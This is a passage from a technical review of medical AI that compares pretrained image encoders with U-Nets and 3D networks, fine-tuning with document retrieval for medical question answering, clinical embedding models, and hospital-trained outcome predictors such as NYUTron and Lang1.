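| Skin (2,075) | Other collections | 0.888 | 0.882 | 0.907 |

DINOv2 beat both U-Nets on all eight outside collections, by between 0.008 and 0.107. Two of the smallest leads, both on skin, are no larger than the 0.013 difference between one training run and its repeat. A hospital using a model trained elsewhere would therefore have done better with DINOv2, but one that trained on its own images and used the model only on similar ones would have gained no accuracy from it.

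The eight collections are not fully independent. All 60 images in one polyp collection also appear in another, so the table omits the 60-image collection. Two of the three skin collections come from the same archive as the training images. Most of the scores come from a single training run. DINOv2 and the U-Nets differ in both design and pretraining, and the study included no pretrained U-Net to separate the two effects.

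Within a task, pretraining helped more when labels were scarce. With 130 polyp images for training, the residual U-Net trailed DINOv2 by 0.101 on images from the same source and by 0.191 on images from other sources. With all 1,305, the gaps shrank to 0.006 and 0.066. Across tasks, the number of training images predicted the gap poorly. On images from other sources, the gap was 0.013 for skin with 518 training images and 0.132 for polyps with 652.

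DINOv2 found no polyp in 13 images that contained one, while the plain U-Net always marked something. Most of the polyps that at least one version of DINOv2 missed entirely were small. At the image size used, a polyp covering 1% of the picture takes up two or three of DINOv2's 256 patches. The U-Nets more often marked healthy tissue as diseased and had slightly more near-total failures overall. A doctor may find a misplaced outline easier to correct than a missing one.

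### How much of the encoder needs to change

Kutlusan and Li also varied how much of the same encoder they trained. BitFit, which changed the encoder least, adjusted only its biases, the constants that each layer adds to its output. LoRA changed two matrices in each of the encoder's 12 blocks.

| What they trained | Weights trained | Dice on outside polyp images |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 385 | 0.541 |
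| Head and biases (BitFit) | 51,841 | 0.704 |
| Head and LoRA, rank 4 | 74,113 | 0.699 |
| Head and LoRA, rank 32 | 590,209 | 0.734 |
| Everything | 22,056,961 | 0.722 |

With its encoder frozen, DINOv2 did much worse than the plain U-Net, but training 0.2% of the weights was enough for it to beat the U-Net. On breast ultrasound, BitFit scored higher than any other version on both external datasets, though Kutlusan and Li had tuned BitFit's learning rate on each task but not LoRA's.

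The rank needed seemed to depend on the type of image. After 20 passes through the training data, skin images gained nothing beyond rank 4, breast images improved up to rank 16, and polyps were still improving at rank 32. When the team doubled the training time, the advantage of rank 16 over rank 4 fell from 0.030 to 0.001 on one outside breast collection and from 0.023 to 0.014 on the other, so the low-rank versions had mostly been learning more slowly. On polyps, however, the benefit of a high rank remained. The team found no property of the images that predicted the right rank.

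Comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning have a similar problem, because the result can depend on the LoRA rank. At rank 8, full fine-tuning was significantly better on two of the three skin collections. At rank 32, LoRA was significantly better on one of those two, and the difference on the other was no longer significant.

These results cover one encoder, so they do not show whether a medical encoder would need less adaptation. Liu and colleagues at Siemens Healthineers adapted 2D image encoders to CT and MRI scans, and their results provide some evidence that medical encoders also need adaptation. Across ten classification tasks, adding LoRA raised the average AUROC of MedImageInsight from 0.785 to 0.894 and that of MedGemma's image encoder from 0.690 to 0.866. The frozen and adapted versions combined slices the same way, so the gains came from changing the encoder.

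### Flat-image encoders against three-dimensional networks

The Siemens Healthineers tests also included networks built for three-dimensional scans.

| Model | Weights trained per task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 with LoRA | 1.2 million | 0.894 |
| DINOv2, fully fine-tuned (MST) | 23.1 million | 0.869 |
| 3D DenseNet, from random weights | 11.2 million | 0.833 |
| VoCo, a 3D medical model, fully fine-tuned | 50.5 million | 0.793 |

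The DINOv3 encoder was much larger than the encoder in the other DINO row, and the two systems combined slices differently, so these rows do not fairly compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. The DINO systems' lead over the 3D networks is clearer. VoCo performed worse than an encoder trained on photographs, even though it was pretrained on medical volumes.

The number of labelled scans was again part of the reason. For kidney injuries on CT, DINOv3 scored 0.984 and the 3D DenseNet 0.951 with all the training data. With a fifth of the data, which included only 39 scans with an injury, the scores were 0.924 and 0.741.

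The lead was also smaller against PanDx, a system designed for one task, which won a competition to detect pancreatic cancer on CT. PanDx scored 0.949 and DINOv3 with LoRA scored 0.962, but PanDx had trained on detailed outlines of the tumours, while DINOv3 received only a label for each scan. Liu and colleagues suggest that 2D image encoders suit classification because a model can combine evidence from separate slices, whereas outlining an organ requires following its boundary from slice to slice.

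### Continued pretraining on one hospital's X-rays

A hospital usually has far more scans than labels, so it may want to continue an encoder's pretraining on its own archive. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this with up to 3.5 million chest X-rays from the Mayo Clinic. They started from two encoders that were already medical, MedImageInsight and RAD-DINO. MedImageInsight learned by matching X-rays with their reports, as in CLIP, while RAD-DINO used DINOv2, which needs only images. For each amount of data, both encoders trained for the same time on 32 H100 accelerators.

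The table shows results before and after the added training on all 3.5 million X-rays. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is more sensitive than AUROC to false alarms when a disease is rare. F1 combines the share of misplaced tubes that a model found with the share of its alarms that were correct.

| Task | Measure | MedImageInsight | RAD-DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 labels, Mayo Clinic | AUPRC | 0.503 → 0.528 | 0.496 → 0.504 |
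| Rib fractures, Mayo Clinic | AUPRC | 0.451 → 0.518 | 0.428 → 0.461 |
| Misplaced tubes, Mayo Clinic | F1 | 0.298 → 0.332 | 0.302 → 0.413 |
| Seven findings, outside collection (VinDr) | AUPRC | 0.520 → 0.589 | 0.602 → 0.577 |

MedImageInsight gained more on diseases, while RAD-DINO gained more on tubes. Radiologists' reports often mention tubes only briefly, so training on reports gives an encoder little signal for representing tubes in detail. When the team added labels for the tubes in each X-ray, which GPT-4o had extracted from the reports, MedImageInsight's F1 on misplaced tubes rose further, to 0.372. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, because MedImageInsight has about four times as many weights as RAD-DINO and had previously trained on different images.

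The paper's most quoted result is that 30,000 X-rays from one hospital can be enough to beat the publicly released encoders, which MedImageInsight did on rib fractures. RAD-DINO needed 100,000 for the same task, and some measures of the generated reports improved only with a million or more. The team also trained the classifiers on top of the encoders with about 1.5 million labelled X-rays, so a hospital with only 30,000 X-rays in total could not repeat the experiment.

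The benefit of more data was steady but small. Ilse and colleagues fitted the curve

AUPRC = c xᵏ

where x is the number of X-rays, c is a constant, and k was 0.012 for MedImageInsight and 0.004 for RAD-DINO. Multiplying the data by ten therefore raises MedImageInsight's average AUPRC by only about 3%. A 10% improvement would take about 2,800 times as much data, if the curve held that far. Larger datasets also got longer training, so even this small gain may not be due to the data alone.

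RAD-DINO got worse on the outside collection as it trained on more Mayo Clinic X-rays. The team saw signs of forgetting and suggested that the original encoder's training data may have been closer to the outside images. MedImageInsight improved on the same collection, so continued pretraining does not always cause this decline.

### Pretraining on the test datasets' own images

Palés Huix and colleagues tried pretraining on much smaller collections. They used the older DINO method to train a ResNet152 network on the images in each of their four datasets, without the labels, and compared it with DINOv2. They used the same measures as in their earlier tests (kappa for retinas, recall for skin lesions and AUROC for the others).

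| Images | Number | Frozen: ResNet152 | Frozen: DINOv2 | Retrained: ResNet152 | Retrained: DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | 3,662 | 0.855 | 0.881 | 0.898 | 0.909 |
| Mammograms | 10,239 | 0.920 | 0.905 | 0.954 | 0.966 |
| Skin lesions | 25,333 | 0.610 | 0.569 | 0.818 | 0.859 |
| Chest X-rays | 224,316 | 0.708 | 0.722 | 0.810 | 0.812 |

With the encoders frozen, pretraining on the target images beat DINOv2 on only two of the four datasets in their own figures, although they describe it as the clear winner in the text of their supplement. It beat pretraining on ImageNet photographs on three of the four, which is a fairer comparison because both used a ResNet152. After full retraining, DINOv2 was ahead on every dataset and the two versions of ResNet152 were almost equal. Labelled training seems to have supplied most of what the extra pretraining had added.

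### A brain-scan model trained on routine hospital scans

In the largest experiment, *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models*, Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues (2026) built NeuroVFM from head and neck CT and MRI scans that the Michigan Medicine health system had collected over two decades. The archive held 5.24 million volumes from 566,915 examinations, and the team set aside the last year's scans for testing. Such scans are scarce on the public web partly because a patient's face can be reconstructed from them.

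NeuroVFM learns without labels or reports. As in DINOv2, a student network learns from a teacher network. Most of each volume is hidden from the student, which uses the rest to predict the teacher's embeddings for the hidden part. Because the student predicts embeddings, it does not have to reproduce every detail of the hidden image.

The team froze NeuroVFM and five other encoders and trained the same kind of head on each. NeuroVFM averaged an AUROC of 0.927 across 82 CT diagnoses and 0.925 across 74 MRI diagnoses.

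| Compared with | Pretraining data | NeuroVFM's lead in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| HLIP | Michigan scans with reports | 0.010 |
| NeuroMAE | Michigan scans | 0.016 |
| DINOv3 | Photographs | 0.022 |
| BiomedCLIP | Figures and captions from articles | 0.029 |
| Prima (MRI only) | Michigan scans with reports | 0.039 |

The most informative comparison is with NeuroMAE, which had the same network design and the same scans as NeuroVFM but learned by reconstructing hidden parts of the image. On these figures, it was only about 0.007 ahead of DINOv3. Most of NeuroVFM's lead over DINOv3 therefore depended on the training method as well as the hospital's data.

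NeuroVFM's AUROC also rose by 0.07 to 0.10 as the team increased the training data from 5% of the scans to all of them, with no sign of levelling off. With 5%, roughly a quarter of a million volumes, it would have scored below the publicly available DINOv3. The team did not try LoRA on DINOv3, so it is unclear how much of NeuroVFM's lead would remain after adaptation.

Kondepudi and colleagues also connected NeuroVFM to a language model that wrote draft reports, and ran the system for one week in January 2026 without letting it affect care. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on urgent and non-urgent cases, was 92.6%, compared with 71.2% for GPT-5, which was constrained by OpenAI's input limits. This supports using hospital scans for training, but the system missed 21 of the 155 patients with a critical finding, too many for it to screen patients on its own.

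*A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) describes a newer encoder trained on 9.08 million Michigan Medicine scans. Unlike NeuroVFM, it learns by matching images with text.

### The sceptical case from outside medicine

A specialised foundation model can look better than it is if its developers compare it with weak alternatives. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, tested this in genomics, satellite imaging and time-series forecasting. They built an automatic search that uses only the labelled data for the task. It takes a small, ordinary network, adjusts how wide a stretch of the input each layer covers, and tunes the training settings.

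On 18 genomics tasks, the tuned networks averaged 0.761, compared with 0.725 for the best foundation model and 0.697 for one with 2.5 billion weights. Their lead came from tuning, since the same two types of network scored 0.694 and 0.680 without the search. The comparison somewhat favours the tuned networks, because the team took the foundation models' scores from earlier work and did not search for better settings for them.

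The tuned networks classified satellite images as well as the latest foundation models did. For forecasting, Xu and colleagues used linear autoregression, which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of past values. This method had done poorly in an earlier test that limited it to five past values. When Xu and colleagues allowed up to several hundred, it matched or beat every open foundation model they tested.

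Weak baselines can also exaggerate the advantage of pretrained models in medical imaging. On the largest external polyp dataset, a widely cited score for U-Net is 0.512, but Kutlusan and Li's plain U-Net reached 0.738, mainly because of its training recipe. DINOv2 led that U-Net by 0.031, but would have led by 0.257 against the older score. In the Siemens Healthineers study, several of the 3D networks were standard designs, and PanDx came much closer to DINOv3 on pancreatic cancer than those designs did.

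Weak baselines do not explain all of DINOv2's advantage. Kutlusan and Li trained five configurations of the residual U-Net on 326 polyp images, and the best still scored 0.103 lower than DINOv2 on images from other sources. The U-Nets matched DINOv2 only on images from the same source as the training data.

### Labels, computing, upkeep and reuse

A hospital with only a few dozen positive cases has good reason to adapt an existing encoder. A better encoder can also reduce the number of labels needed. Kondepudi and colleagues estimated that NeuroVFM needed 32% to 56% fewer positive CT cases and 7% to 38% fewer positive MRI cases than the other encoders to reach the same performance.

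Continued pretraining can be cheap if a hospital already has the images. At $2.95 an hour for an H100, the price EconoTimes reported for late November 2026, the Mayo Clinic run with 30,000 X-rays would cost about $31 and the run with 3.5 million about $3,900. These figures exclude the cost of preparing and de-identifying the X-rays.

Reusing an encoder saves storage only when the hospital has enough tasks. The smallest DINOv2 has 22 million weights and needs about 0.6 million more for each task at rank 32, so it takes up less space than separate plain U-Nets when there are four or more tasks. The large DINOv3 has 300 million weights and would take up less space than separate 3D DenseNets only with about thirty or more tasks.

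LoRA also lacks one advantage of a frozen encoder, which can process a scan once and pass the embedding to any number of heads. If each task has its own LoRA matrices, the encoder has to process the scan again for each task. For a hospital that checks each CT scan for dozens of conditions, this could take more compute over the years than training did.

Heads and LoRA matrices work only with the encoder they were trained on, so a hospital that replaces the encoder has to retrain and retest all of them. It may have little reason to switch quickly, since Liu and colleagues found almost no difference between DINOv2 and DINOv3 after adaptation. Updating a shared encoder can also make individual tasks worse. Training RAD-DINO on the Mayo Clinic's X-rays raised its average AUPRC at that hospital but lowered its score for a raised diaphragm from 0.417 to 0.401. With a separate network for each task,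 the hospital could have kept the old diaphragm network and updated the others.

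## Experiments that set fine-tuning against document retrieval

Fine-tuning and continued pretraining store new knowledge in a model's weights, while retrieval supplies it in the prompt. Researchers have not settled which works better in medicine, and *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review published in September, describes the comparison as unclear. Of two experiments from spring 2026, one favoured medical training and the other favoured document retrieval.

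### How retrieval works

A typical retrieval system works in four steps.

1. A program splits the documents into passages, often of 100 to 500 words.
2. An embedding model, usually separate from the model that writes the answer, turns each passage into an embedding.
3. The same embedding model processes the question, and the program finds the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's.
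4. The program places the best few passages in the prompt with the question, and the language model writes an answer.

Retrieval systems usually measure similarity as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. If the question's embedding is (3, 4), a passage at (4, 3) has a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, and one at (4, −3) has a similarity of 0. Many systems also use BM25, a formula that scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight.

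Retrieval can supply facts that the language model never learned in training by adding documents to the prompt. When a guideline changes, the hospital can replace the document without retraining the model. But the search has to find the right passage, and the embedding model it uses may also have been trained on a corpus with few clinical notes. If its embeddings of "RA" and "rheumatoid arthritis" are far apart, a search for the disease can miss a note that contains only the abbreviation. A language model that can interpret the abbreviation cannot make up for this, because the note never reaches the prompt.

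### Gemma and MedGemma with and without passages

*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared Gemma 3 4B with MedGemma 4B, its medical version, each with and without retrieved passages. Each of the four combinations answered the 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set three times, and Buskila scored the majority answer to each question. The repetitions agreed at least 99% of the time.

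The passages came from the explanations attached to questions in MedMCQA, a different exam set. Buskila left out the MedMCQA questions and answer options to avoid leaking answers. A program split the explanations into 512-token pieces and searched them using each MedQA question and its four options. It discarded pieces with a cosine similarity below 0.7 and ranked the rest by a score weighted 60% on embeddings and 40% on shared words. The top three went into the prompt, which warned the model that they might not be relevant.

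| Model | Without passages | With passages | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% | 47.3% | +0.9 (−1.8 to 3.5) |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 51.4% | −1.9 (−4.4 to 0.7) |

Without retrieved passages, MedGemma scored 6.8 points higher than Gemma, far more than chance would explain. Retrieval gave neither model a significant gain. The confidence intervals, calculated from Buskila's counts of changed answers, allow at most a modest gain for Gemma and almost none for MedGemma. The intervals overlap, so the experiment does not show that retrieval works worse with a medical model.

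The small net changes hide many individual ones. With passages, Gemma corrected 156 of its wrong answers and spoiled 145 of its right ones, while MedGemma corrected 124 and spoiled 148. If A is a model's accuracy without passages, f the share of its wrong answers that become right, and b the share of its right answers that become wrong, then accuracy changes by

(1 − A) f − A b

For Gemma, f was 0.23 and b was 0.25. A more accurate model gives more right answers that the passages can spoil, so at 85% accuracy, passages must be 5.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one to break even. The different wording of the two prompts may have caused some of the changes, since the experiment included no prompt with deliberately irrelevant passages.

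MedGemma scored about 11 points lower than in Google's own tests, and Gemma about 4 points lower. Buskila ran versions compressed to four bits per weight, which can reduce accuracy and may not affect both models equally.

### Why the passages did not help

Buskila offers four possible reasons but cannot choose between them. Exam questions may depend more on reasoning than on facts, and explanations written for other questions may be a poor source. A model with 4 billion parameters may be too small to use three passages while solving a problem. MedGemma may already have learned most of what the passages contain.

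Some evidence suggests that the benefit of retrieval depends on the source and the search method. Sultana, Moosa and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering*, used the same 1,273 questions with passages from medical textbooks. Their best set-up raised the accuracy of Med42-8B, a medical model, from 55.5% to 60.5%, and that of a Gemma 3 model from 55.9% to 58.6%. A language model rewrote each patient's story as a short query in textbook terms, the program retrieved up to 150 passages, and another model picked the best six. The passages followed the textbooks' sections and never ended mid-sentence. In an early trial, retrieving passages cut to a fixed length, as in Buskila's experiment, did about as well as no retrieval.

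Sultana and colleagues tried 40 set-ups on the test questions, so the best score is probably partly due to luck. They found that Med42-8B scored 59.7% without any documents when prompted to reason step by step, nearly as high as its best score with retrieval. This supports the view that these questions depend heavily on reasoning.

In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, four medical models, including MedGemma 4B, averaged 67% on radiology questions both with and without ordinary retrieval. Adding several steps of searching and reasoning raised the average to 75%, but the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from better searching and how much from more reasoning.

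Model size seems to explain less. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five general models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten sets of medical questions. Retrieval usually changed scores by no more than one or two points, even for the largest models. The researchers conclude that models make poor use of retrieved evidence.

One of their results suggests that how well the documents match the questions also matters. When the questions came from PubMed literature, retrieving PubMed abstracts raised Llama 3.1 70B's ROUGE-L score from 21.9 to 29.0. On the six other sets of open-ended questions, retrieving PubMed abstracts changed its score by between −2.6 and +0.5. ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording with a reference answer, so the model may have gained partly by repeating phrases from the abstracts.

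### Drawing the conclusions of meta-analyses

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) asks models to write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses published between 2018 and 2025. A meta-analysis combines the results of earlier studies on one question. Ha and colleagues kept only meta-analyses whose conclusions a reader could infer from the abstracts of the included studies, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the right documents contain the information needed for the answer.

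One study compared Gemma and MedGemma, both with 27 billion parameters, on writing conclusions for 81 published meta-analyses. In one setting, the model received only the title of a meta-analysis, broke it into smaller questions and answered them from memory. In another, it received the abstracts of all the included studies. In a more realistic setting, it had to search 25,000 abstracts, of which 2,250 belonged to the 81 meta-analyses. Three language models scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 by how well it matched the published one.

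| Material supplied | Gemma 27B | MedGemma 27B | MedGemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 1.77 | 2.17 | 0.40 |
| Ten abstracts per search | 2.31 | 2.46 | 0.15 |
| Five abstracts per search | 2.37 | 2.68 | 0.31 |
| Abstracts of all included studies | 2.58 | 2.72 | 0.14 |
| The same abstracts with findings reversed | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The right abstracts helped both models significantly, Gemma more than MedGemma. MedGemma's lead over Gemma was significant with the title only (p = 0.004) but not with all the abstracts (p = 0.054). Ha and colleagues conclude that source material largely cancels the benefit of medical training.

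That conclusion is less secure than the finding that documents help. A p-value of 0.054 narrowly misses the usual threshold. If the two leads vary independently, the drop of 0.26 between them has a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.57, so it could be due to chance. Annotators with medical backgrounds scored the conclusions for 20 of the meta-analyses and gave MedGemma leads of 0.43 without abstracts and 0.15 with them. Neither lead was significant in such a small sample, but both were close to the leads the language models gave. MedGemma also kept a lead of 0.31 when the search returned five abstracts at a time, so a medical model may still be useful to a hospital whose search is imperfect.

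The models scored lower when given abstracts with reversed findings than when given the title alone, because they wrote false conclusions from the false evidence. Ha and colleagues treat this as a failure to recognise misinformation, but they had instructed the models to rely strictly on the supplied text and not to add outside knowledge, so the test partly measures how well the models followed instructions. Many retrieval systems use similar instructions, and one bad document could mislead them in the same way.

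### Exam passages and source studies

The results of the two experiments conflict most clearly when Gemma has documents and MedGemma does not. Gemma scored 6.0 percentage points lower than MedGemma in Buskila's test, but 0.41 points higher on the five-point scale in the test by Ha and colleagues.

The documents probably account for much of this. An abstract in the meta-analysis test might report how far a drug lowered blood pressure in one trial. The conclusion depends on that detail, and few models will have memorised it. A passage in the exam test explains the answer to a different question. It might name the right antibiotic for pneumonia, but the model still has to work out from the patient's age, symptoms and history that the patient has pneumonia. Exam knowledge also appears in many textbooks and websites, so a medical model is likely to have learned it already. This fits the theoretical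 prediction that retrieval helps most with rare facts.

But the models in the meta-analysis test were also nearly seven times larger and worked through the problem in steps, while those in the exam test had to return a single letter. Testing the 4B models on the meta-analysis task would show how much size matters, and giving the 27B models exam questions with passages known to contain the needed facts would test the effect of the documents.

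### General and medical embedding models for clinical search

Neither experiment searched patient notes, where shorthand makes retrieval harder for the embedding model. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of search in *CliniQ*, using 1,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III split into 16,550 passages of 100 words. The 1,246 queries were names of diseases, procedures and drugs. When a passage did not contain the exact term, GPT-4o judged whether it was relevant. On a sample, its judgements agreed closely with those of two senior medical students.

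The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1/r across queries, where r is the position of the first relevant passage in the results. If r is 1 for one query and 4 for another, the mean is (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625.

| Search method | Type | Within one patient's note | Across all notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed-v2 (7B) | General | 0.866 | 0.595 |
| gte-Qwen2 (7B) | General | 0.846 | 0.604 |
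| BMRetriever (7B) | Medical | 0.837 | 0.590 |
| MedCPT (0.2B) | Medical | 0.842 | 0.472 |
| bge-base (0.1B) | General | 0.825 | 0.550 |
| BM25 | Shared words | 0.717 | 0.592 |

The best general models did slightly better than the best medical ones. Among the small models, MedCPT beat bge-base when searching within one note but did worse when searching across all notes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the medical models failed to do better because they were trained on biomedical text rather than patient notes. MedCPT, for example, was trained on PubMed searches.

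Even the best model, NV-Embed-v2, had trouble with abbreviations. Within one note, it scored 0.877 when the passage contained the exact term and 0.715 when it contained only an abbreviation, while bge-base fell from 0.874 to 0.552. This breakdown included no medical embedding model, so it does not show whether medical training would help with abbreviations. Combining BM25 with two general embedding models gave the best overall results, 0.899 within one note and 0.670 across all notes.

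Some medical models fail at search because they weren't trained for it. In *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Mikkelsen (2026) tested two older models, BioBERT and ClinicalBERT, which learned from journal articles and hospital notes by predicting hidden words. In keyword searches of 500 medical transcriptions, they scored 0.165 and 0.129, compared with 0.768 for the general model Nomic Embed. For both medical models, the average cosine similarity between random pairs of embeddings was above 0.9, so the embeddings barely distinguished one document from another.

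A follow-up, *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction* (Mikkelsen, 2026), compared models built on the same design on collections of 100 documents. The original BERT, a general model without search training, scored 0.250. BioBERT, which adds training on biomedical text, scored 0.398, and bge-base, which adds search training, scored 0.872. Biomedical text therefore seems to help somewhat, but search training helps far more.

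The two kinds of training can also work together. In the cardiology search test in *CardioEmbed* (2025), a general embedding model ranked the right passage first for 93.8% of queries, compared with 83.7% for a medical one. Training the general model on cardiology raised its score to 99.6%. But general models don't always beat medical ones. *Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that its own medical model did better than general ones on every type of task in its benchmark.

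A weak embedding model is unlikely to have caused the exam result, because Buskila used Nomic Embed, the family that came first on the medical transcriptions.

### Larger models and patient records

Neither main experiment compared a general model with a medical one above 27 billion parameters. Ha and colleagues also tested two stronger general models, and documents helped these less. Adding the abstracts of all the included studies raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 2.90 to 3.16 and o4-mini's from 2.70 to 2.79. Both models date from 2025, and current models could gain even less if they have memorised more of the literature.

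The main experiments also used no real patient records. When a doctor asks when a patient last had a CT scan, training the model on medical text cannot replace retrieval, because the answer is in a record that changes with every visit. The hospital has to find the right notes whichever model it uses, and the model has to be able to read them. Training on clinical notes might improve that reading, as Me-LLaMA's large gain on shorthand suggests, while knowledge of exam material would matter less.

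*Evaluating RAG Configurations for Clinical Information Extraction from EHR Notes* uses real notes from aged care and compares general and medical embedding models, retrieving 1 to 20 passages. To measure how much medical training helps with this task, researchers would also need to vary the model that reads the passages, giving the same ones to a general model and to a version of it trained on notes from another hospital.

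## Predictions from patient records by general and hospital-trained models

Retrieval helps when the answer is in the patient's record, but hospitals also want to predict outcomes that are not yet in it, such as death during the stay, length of stay, readmission within 30 days of discharge, and an insurer's refusal to pay. A prediction model estimates the probability of each outcome from what staff have recorded so far.

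Models can make these predictions from clinical notes or coded records. A coded record is a dated list of standard codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and test results, without the text staff wrote alongside them.

Labels for these tasks are unusually easy to obtain, because the hospital's records later show who came back and who died, and nobody has to read and judge the notes. A large hospital system can therefore collect hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, far more than most of the imaging studies had. But the outcomes can be rare. At NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, about 11% of patients return within 30 days and just under 2% die in hospital. A model that always predicted survival would be right about 98% of the time, so researchers usually report AUROC rather than accuracy.

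### Early tests on clinical notes

*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* compared 12 models on three tasks made from MIMIC notes, all of which test reading rather than forecasting. In MedNLI, the model decides whether a doctor's statement follows from a sentence in a note. In RadQA, it finds the answer to a question in a radiology report. In CLIP (unrelated to the image model of that name), it picks out the sentences in a discharge summary that call for follow-up. The table shows six of the models.

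| Model | Parameters | Main pretraining text | MedNLI (accuracy) | RadQA (F1) | CLIP (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioClinRoBERTa | 345 million | PubMed and clinical notes | 0.900 | 0.759 | 0.805 |
| GatorTron | 345 million | Clinical notes | 0.883 | 0.759 | 0.791 |
| RoBERTa | 345 million | General | 0.852 | 0.684 | 0.793 |
| PubMedGPT | 2.7 billion | PubMed | 0.870 | 0.698 | 0.819 |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | General | 0.869 | 0.729 | 0.780 |
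| GPT-3, prompted only | 175 billion | Undisclosed | 0.805 | 0.619 | 0.154 |

BioClinRoBERTa and RoBERTa have the same architecture and had similar amounts of training, so the difference in their performance probably comes mostly from the text they were trained on. PubMedGPT scored 10 points higher than GatorTron on the US medical licensing exam but lower on two of the three clinical-note tasks, so medical knowledge and the ability to read notes are partly separate.

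The comparison favoured the clinical models, because both had trained on MIMIC-III notes and the tests came from MIMIC. All the models in the table except GPT-3 were also fine-tuned on labelled examples, while GPT-3 received only prompts. When the smaller models had only 49 labelled questions from RadQA, GPT-3 did better than the clinical ones. GPT-3 is now several generations old.

The paper also asks when a small clinical model pays for its own pretraining. Training on a token takes about three times as much computing as processing one. If the clinical model has P_c parameters and trains on D tokens, and the general model has P_g parameters and is already trained, their total costs are equal after

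T = 3 P_c D / (P_g − P_c)

tokens of use. For a clinical model with 770 million parameters trained on 38 billion tokens, and a general model with 3 billion parameters that performs about as well, T is about 39 billion. University of Florida Health records roughly 15 billion tokens of notes a year, so a hospital system of that size would break even in about two and a half years if it ran the model once over each note, and sooner if it used the model for several tasks.

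### NYUTron and its trial on live discharges

In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) pretrained NYUTron, a model with 109 million parameters, to fill in hidden words in 7.25 million notes from four NYU Langone hospitals. They then fine-tuned it separately for five prediction tasks and tested it on notes written after the training period.

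For four of the tasks, they compared it with a traditional model built from decision trees, which used coded facts such as age, heart rate or insurance provider.

| Task | NYUTron's AUROC | Lead over traditional model |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.799 | 0.054 |
| Death in hospital | 0.949 | 0.074 |
| Length of stay, in four ranges | 0.787 | 0.123 |
| Insurance denial | 0.872 | 0.147 |
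| Burden of chronic illness, in four grades | 0.894 | No comparison |

The last task estimates a missing score called the Charlson comorbidity index, which summarises a patient's long-term diseases.

In predicting readmission, language models pretrained on web and biomedical text scored 0.024 to 0.032 lower than NYUTron after the same fine-tuning. A model that had also trained on notes from the University of Florida scored 0.801, practically the same as NYUTron. With plenty of labels, pretraining on clinical notes therefore helped about as much whether or not the notes came from NYU Langone. With only 1,000 labelled examples, NYUTron did better than the Florida model, though results at that size varied a lot between runs.

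From January to April 2022, researchers ran NYUTron on discharge notes as doctors signed them, without letting the predictions affect care. Of 29,286 discharges, 3,271 led to a readmission within 30 days. NYUTron flagged 2,692 of these, or 82%, and its AUROC was 0.787. Only 20.6% of its alerts were correct, which implies about 13,100 alerts, covering 45% of discharges.

Six physicians then reviewed 100 of the readmissions that NYUTron had predicted and judged 27 of them preventable. If that share held for all the readmissions it predicted, about one alert in 18 would have preceded a preventable readmission. At that rate, a follow-up phone call to each flagged patient might be worthwhile, but keeping them all in hospital longer would not be. Because nobody acted on the alerts, the trial cannot show whether NYUTron would reduce readmissions.

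Its accuracy also differed between departments. In the team's retrospective tests, its AUROC for predicting readmission was 0.901 in neurology and 0.680 in internal medicine outside cancer care.

### Lang1 and the ReMedE benchmark

NYUTron is small by current standards and can only classify text. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Oermann and Chen, 2025) describes its successor, Lang1, a family of models that can also generate text. The team trained three models from random weights, with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

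Like the Michigan brain-scan model described earlier, Lang1 was trained on the archive of one health system. The corpus holds 80 billion tokens of NYU Langone notes, from 180 million documents about 11.7 million patients, written between 2003 and 2023. The team added 627 billion tokens of mostly web text. Notes made up half of the training data, compared with almost none of Llama 2's corpus, because the team sampled equally from both sources. The 1-billion-parameter model, Lang1-1B, was trained on 314.5 billion tokens, equivalent to about two passes through the notes and one pass through about a quarter of the web text.

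The team tested the models on ReMedE, a benchmark that uses the same five tasks as NYUTron but new test notes from 2024. Each note comes with a multiple-choice question, such as whether the patient will be readmitted within 30 days, where option A is "no" and option B is "yes". The model's prediction is the probability it assigns to each letter.

Without fine-tuning, neither general nor specialised models did well on four of the five tasks, where AUROC ranged from 0.366 to 0.717. The general models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Models that rank well on the MedQA exam also did poorly. The exception was predicting death in hospital, where the best model reached 0.942. This is probably because an admission note describes how ill the patient is, and general models have learned which conditions kill people. Medical knowledge is little help in predicting whether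 an insurer will pay, because that depends on the insurer's rules and the hospital's paperwork.

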